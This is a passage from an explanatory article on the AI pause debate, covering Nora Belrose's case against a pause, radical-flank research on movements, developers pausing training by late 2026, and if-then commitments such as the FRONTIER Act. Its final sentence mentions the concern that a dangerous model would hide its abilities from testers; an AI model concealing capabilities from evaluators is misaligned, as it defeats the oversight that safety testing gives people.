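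Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the opposing case in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She argued that safety researchers learn by working with the most capable models, so a pause would slow them too. It could also move research to countries that take less care. And if chips kept improving during the pause, developers could make a sudden leap when it ended, leaving society less time to adapt. A well-enforced global pause would keep research from moving to less careful countries, but it would require at least an agreement between the United States and China.

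Campaigners also disagree about whether demanding a pause hurts moderate proposals. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested a similar question in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, using invented climate and animal rights groups. A radical group's tactics, such as damaging property, made a moderate group more popular, but its more extreme goals did not. This gives little support to the idea that merely asking for a pause makes audits look reasonable, though it is also no evidence that asking does harm.

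By late 2026 the idea was much less unusual, and leading developers were themselves pausing training and proposing compulsory delays. Pause campaigners may have made these steps easier to propose, but the summer's attacks are a more obvious cause.

An if-then commitment is a possible compromise. Developers agree in advance to stop when a model passes a stated danger point. The FRONTIER Act's power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk is a version of this. People who expect a clear warning can accept such a commitment instead of an immediate pause, but it doesn't satisfy people who think there might be no warning because a dangerous model would hide its abilities from testers.
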